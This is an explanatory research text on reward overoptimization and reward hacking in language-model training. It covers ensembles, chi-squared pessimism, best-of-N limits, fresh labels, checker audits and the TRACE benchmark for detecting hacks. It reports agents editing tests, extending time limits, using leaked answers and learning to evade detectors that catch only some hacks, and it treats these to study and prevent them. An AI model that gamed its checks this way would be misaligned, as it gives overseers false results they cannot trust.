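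When the lowest score is used, a good response gets a low score if even one model wrongly rates it poorly. The models' scores also need a common zero. The preference formula fixes only the differences between a model's scores, so one model might score every response to a prompt 5 points higher than the others do, and its score would then never be the lowest.

Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the initial policy. Choosing samples by the ensemble's lowest score or by its variance-penalized score didn't lead to overoptimization, but choosing by the plain mean did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent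 with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

With PPO, the two conservative ensemble rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times stronger (β = 0.2).

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reported a less favourable result in *Helping or Herding?*. They used human preference data and looked for specific exploits instead of relying only on a gold model. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

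Reward model ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds than when they differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarization task with best-of-N, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data rated summaries chosen by a single reward model above the starting policy's 85.3 per cent of the time on average. This rose to 87.3 per cent with an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds and 90 per cent with an ensemble of pretraining seeds. A separate language model that had not seen the preference data detected more reward hacking after RL, so the larger reward model probably shared some of the errors of the models it was judging.

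The ensembles did not prevent exploits that all their members rewarded. After RL for helpfulness, about half of the responses were lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the preference data. In one task, summaries doubled in length, while in another, training for factual accuracy produced short summaries that left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction on unfamiliar text, so they disagree little even when their errors are large.

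Correlation between errors limits what more members can achieve. If each model's error has variance 1 and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of K models has error variance

ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

If the errors of any two reward models have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 0.6 times that of a single model, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it only to 0.5 times. Pretraining each model differently lowers ρ, but pretraining five models is expensive and doesn't remove a bias that comes from the labels.

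Later work has mostly tried to use less compute. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) seeks a measure of uncertainty that takes little compute and can be added to an existing reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that share most of their parameters and methods that average several reward models' parameters into one, and proposes merging a mixture-of-experts reward model. Scoring with a merged model takes less compute, but the model gives only one score, so training can no longer penalize disagreement between models. Merging also wouldn't remove a bias that all the original models shared.

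### Coverage

If reward models can agree and still be wrong, it is safer to assume that the proxy is unreliable wherever it has little data. Researchers call this pessimism. It requires a measure of how well the starting policy's outputs, which supplied the data, represent those of a new policy. That measure is coverage:

C = average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's outputs

A higher C means worse coverage. C is 1 for an unchanged policy, 10 for a policy that always produces an output that originally had a 10 per cent probability, and a million if that probability was one in a million.

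Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's outputs. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the average size of its error on the new policy's outputs:

average error under the new policy ≤ ε√C

With ε = 0.1, a policy that goes from answering "yes" 50 per cent of the time to 90 per cent has C = 1.64, so its average error is at most 0.13. For the policy that always produces the one-in-a-million output, the limit on average error is 100, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

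KL divergence can be small even when C is large. Suppose a policy raises the probability of a one-in-a-million output to 1 per cent and leaves the relative odds of all other outputs unchanged. Its C is about 101, but its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, compared with 0.37 for the yes-or-no policy. Its chi-squared divergence, which is half of C − 1, is 50, compared with 0.32 for the yes-or-no policy.

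### The chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore penalize the chi-squared divergence. With this penalty in place of the KL one, the optimal policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) × max(0, (R(y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a response grows in proportion to its score, whereas with a KL penalty it grows exponentially. If scores range over R points, no response can become more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as before, compared with up to e^(R/β) times under KL.

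In an earlier example, β was 0.1 and a faulty reward model scored a one-in-a-million response two points above all the others. The optimal policy under the KL penalty produced this response 99.8 per cent of the time. Under the chi-squared penalty, the response would become at most 21 times as likely, so the policy would produce it no more than about once in 48,000 attempts. If the response had started at 10 per cent, it would have reached almost 100 per cent under either penalty.

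The penalty restrains rare responses whether or not their scores are accurate. A brilliant answer that starts with a probability of one in a million stays just as rare as the faulty one. This drawback of pessimism is greatest when developers want RL to discover something that the starting policy almost never does.

Huang and colleagues built the penalty into a variant of DPO called χPO. DPO treats β log(π/π₀) as a response's score, and χPO adds the ratio itself, making the score β(π/π₀ + log(π/π₀)). They tested both methods on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o compared the outputs with baseline summaries. The table gives win rates averaged over three seeds.

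| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual setting of one pass and β = 0.05, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO does far less damage than DPO when developers choose too weak a penalty or train for too long. It still got worse after four passes at β = 0.05, so developers who use it still need to watch for a decline. The evidence comes from one small model, one task and an automatic judge.

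### Best-of-N with a pessimistic rule

Best-of-N has only one setting, the number of samples, which determines both how likely it is to find a good response and how likely it is to find an overrated one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that, once N is large enough, its shortfall from a comparison policy with coverage C is at most a constant times

C log(1/ε)/N + ε√N

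when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The first term falls as N grows and the second rises. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and leaving out the constants, the sum is smallest at about 440 samples. At 10,000 samples the second term alone equals the whole range of rewards. The best N varies from prompt to prompt, and developers rarely know it.

The paper's alternative to best-of-N, InferenceTimePessimism, uses the samples to estimate λ in the chi-squared formula, then draws new responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight in that formula. With more samples, the result gets closer to the chi-squared optimum rather than shifting toward more extreme scores. On grade-school math problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while InferenceTimePessimism's levelled off.

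The guarantee is a lower bound on performance, so a run that starts well above it can still decline toward it. The best β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown. Poor coverage also limits every method, because any algorithm has cases in which it falls short of a policy with coverage C by at least a quarter of ε√C.

### What these guarantees assume

The best-of-N results take the reward model as given and assume bounded rewards and a known limit on its mean squared error under the starting policy. The χPO theorem starts one step earlier, from the preference data, and needs more:

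- the starting policy wrote both responses in every comparison;
- people's preferences follow the formula that turns score differences into probabilities;
- the true rewards and the scores implied by the policy are bounded;
- the model can represent the optimal policy under the penalty.

With a suitable β, χPO's shortfall from a comparison policy is then at most proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons. The multiplier includes e^(2R), which is about 7 if true rewards range over 1 point and about 22,000 if they range over 5. The bound shows how the shortfall depends on coverage but doesn't give a usable number for a real training run. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have such a guarantee if preferences can be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

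"True reward" here means the reward that generated the labels. If people reliably prefer flattery, flattery counts as a benefit in the theorem. Pessimism therefore compensates for having too few labels, but that shortage is only part of the gap between the intended goal and the proxy.

For agents that act over many steps, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the chi-squared penalty to changes in how often the agent reaches each state and takes each action there, because one changed action can lead an agent into states it had never visited. The paper proves that such a penalty can ensure that the true reward improves. In every environment tested, including Pan and colleagues' simulators, penalizing changes in visits gave a higher true reward than the usual penalty on action choices. The chi-squared version often did better than the KL version and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty.

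The key assumption is that the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated under the starting policy. Let r be their correlation, and measure each reward in units of its own standard deviation. The proxy then splits into a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder, and the same inequality as before gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)(C − 1))) / r

where C now refers to visits to states and actions. With r = 0.6, C = 1.25 and a proxy gain of 0.46, the true reward rises by at least 0.1. If further training brings the proxy gain to 0.7 but C to 2, the subtracted term is 0.8 and the guarantee disappears. Pan and colleagues found positive correlations even in cases of reward hacking, which is consistent with this result, because a positive correlation protects the true reward only while the policy stays well covered.

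### Fresh preference labels

Collecting new labels during training repairs the proxy directly, because people judge the responses that the policy has started to produce. Suppose the policy initially gives a response that the reward model overrates once in a million samples. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 responses, so it has an 18 per cent chance of including that response. If training raises the response's frequency to 1 per cent, 1,000 comparisons between new responses will include it about 20 times. The reward model can then learn that people dislike it.

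Huang and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 as evidence that fresh feedback from people or AI models reduces overoptimization. They add that collecting it is costly and often impractical. Developers have to pay for new judgments in every round, and if the rounds are far apart, the policy can exploit the old reward model in between. Labels from an AI model are cheaper but introduce another proxy.

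Fresh labels can't correct an error that the labellers themselves make. GPT-4o's users gave plenty of up-to-date feedback, and the reward based on it may have contributed to the model's flattery. More careful judges might have noticed the problem, but their labels cost more than users' thumbs-up ratings.

### Stronger checkers and audits

The equivalent fix in RLVR is a better checker. The evolved sorting program that returned an empty list would have failed a second test that checked that the output contained the same items as the input. Running such a test takes almost no compute, but someone has to think of including it.

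False passes, where the checker accepts a wrong answer, do the most harm on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000, and the checker passes 1 per cent of wrong answers. About 91 per cent of the rewarded answers are then wrong. Reducing the false-pass rate to 0.01 per cent lowers that share to 9 per cent. On a problem that the model solves half the time, only 1 per cent of rewarded answers are wrong, even with the weaker checker.

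Stricter tests can also reject correct answers, for instance by requiring one output format when the task allows several. Training then teaches the model to use that format. Even a checker that verifies the result perfectly doesn't measure other things developers want, such as maintainable code.

An audit looks for such faults across all the training environments. This takes time, as Anthropic's month-long freeze in April 2026 showed. An audit can find loopholes before a model does, but it depends on the auditors imagining how a more capable model might behave. Inoculation prompting can limit the spread of misbehaviour from any loopholes that remain, though it doesn't close them.

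### Detecting hacks by comparison

Developers can also inspect what the model did and discard rewards that it earned by cheating. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a benchmark that measures how well language models can do this inspection. It contains 517 records of a coding agent at work, averaging about 26 turns each. Of these, 249 are free of hacks, and the rest cover 54 kinds of exploit, from editing the tests to extending a time limit instead of speeding up the program.

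Each detector received either a single record or a group of up to ten, similar to the group of answers that GRPO scores together. GPT-5.2, the best of the models tested, scored 45 per cent on single records and 63 per cent when it could compare several. Claude Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm on single records, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points with groups of ten. These were the leading models of January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

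The scores are macro F1 scores, although the paper sometimes describes them as the share of hacks that the models caught. F1 combines the share of hacks that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and macro F1 averages this with the same calculation for honest records. On the full set of records, tossing a coin would score about 50 per cent, so a score of 45 for single records is very weak, and 63 is a modest improvement.

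The detectors were much better at identifying test tampering than leaked information or misused tools, which they could recognize only by understanding the task's purpose. They also tended not to flag a hack if the user in the record had accepted the result or the agent had openly described its shortcut.

Comparing answers within a group exposes hacks more reliably when most of the group is honest. Deshpande and colleagues varied the share of honest records from 25 to 90 per cent, and all the models identified hacks more accurately as that share rose. This is a weakness during RL because a successful exploit spreads. Once all eight answers in a GRPO group use the same loophole, no honest answer remains for comparison, so detection is most useful early in a run.

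Detection requires a long reading task for every group of answers, and human time to check the alarms. In one analysis, three of the best detectors wrongly flagged the same 3.5 per cent of honest records. Suppose a detector has that false-alarm rate and catches 60 per cent of hacks. If 1 per cent of records contain a hack, about 85 per cent of its alarms will be false, and tired reviewers may start to dismiss the correct ones too.

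A language model also wrote the records in TRACE, with instructions to include particular hacks, and three engineers checked them. Hacks that arise during real training could be easier or harder to detect than these. If developers subtract reward whenever a detector raises an alarm, the detector becomes part of the proxy. For example, if the detector catches test editing but misses the use of leaked answers, the policy will learn to use leaked answers.
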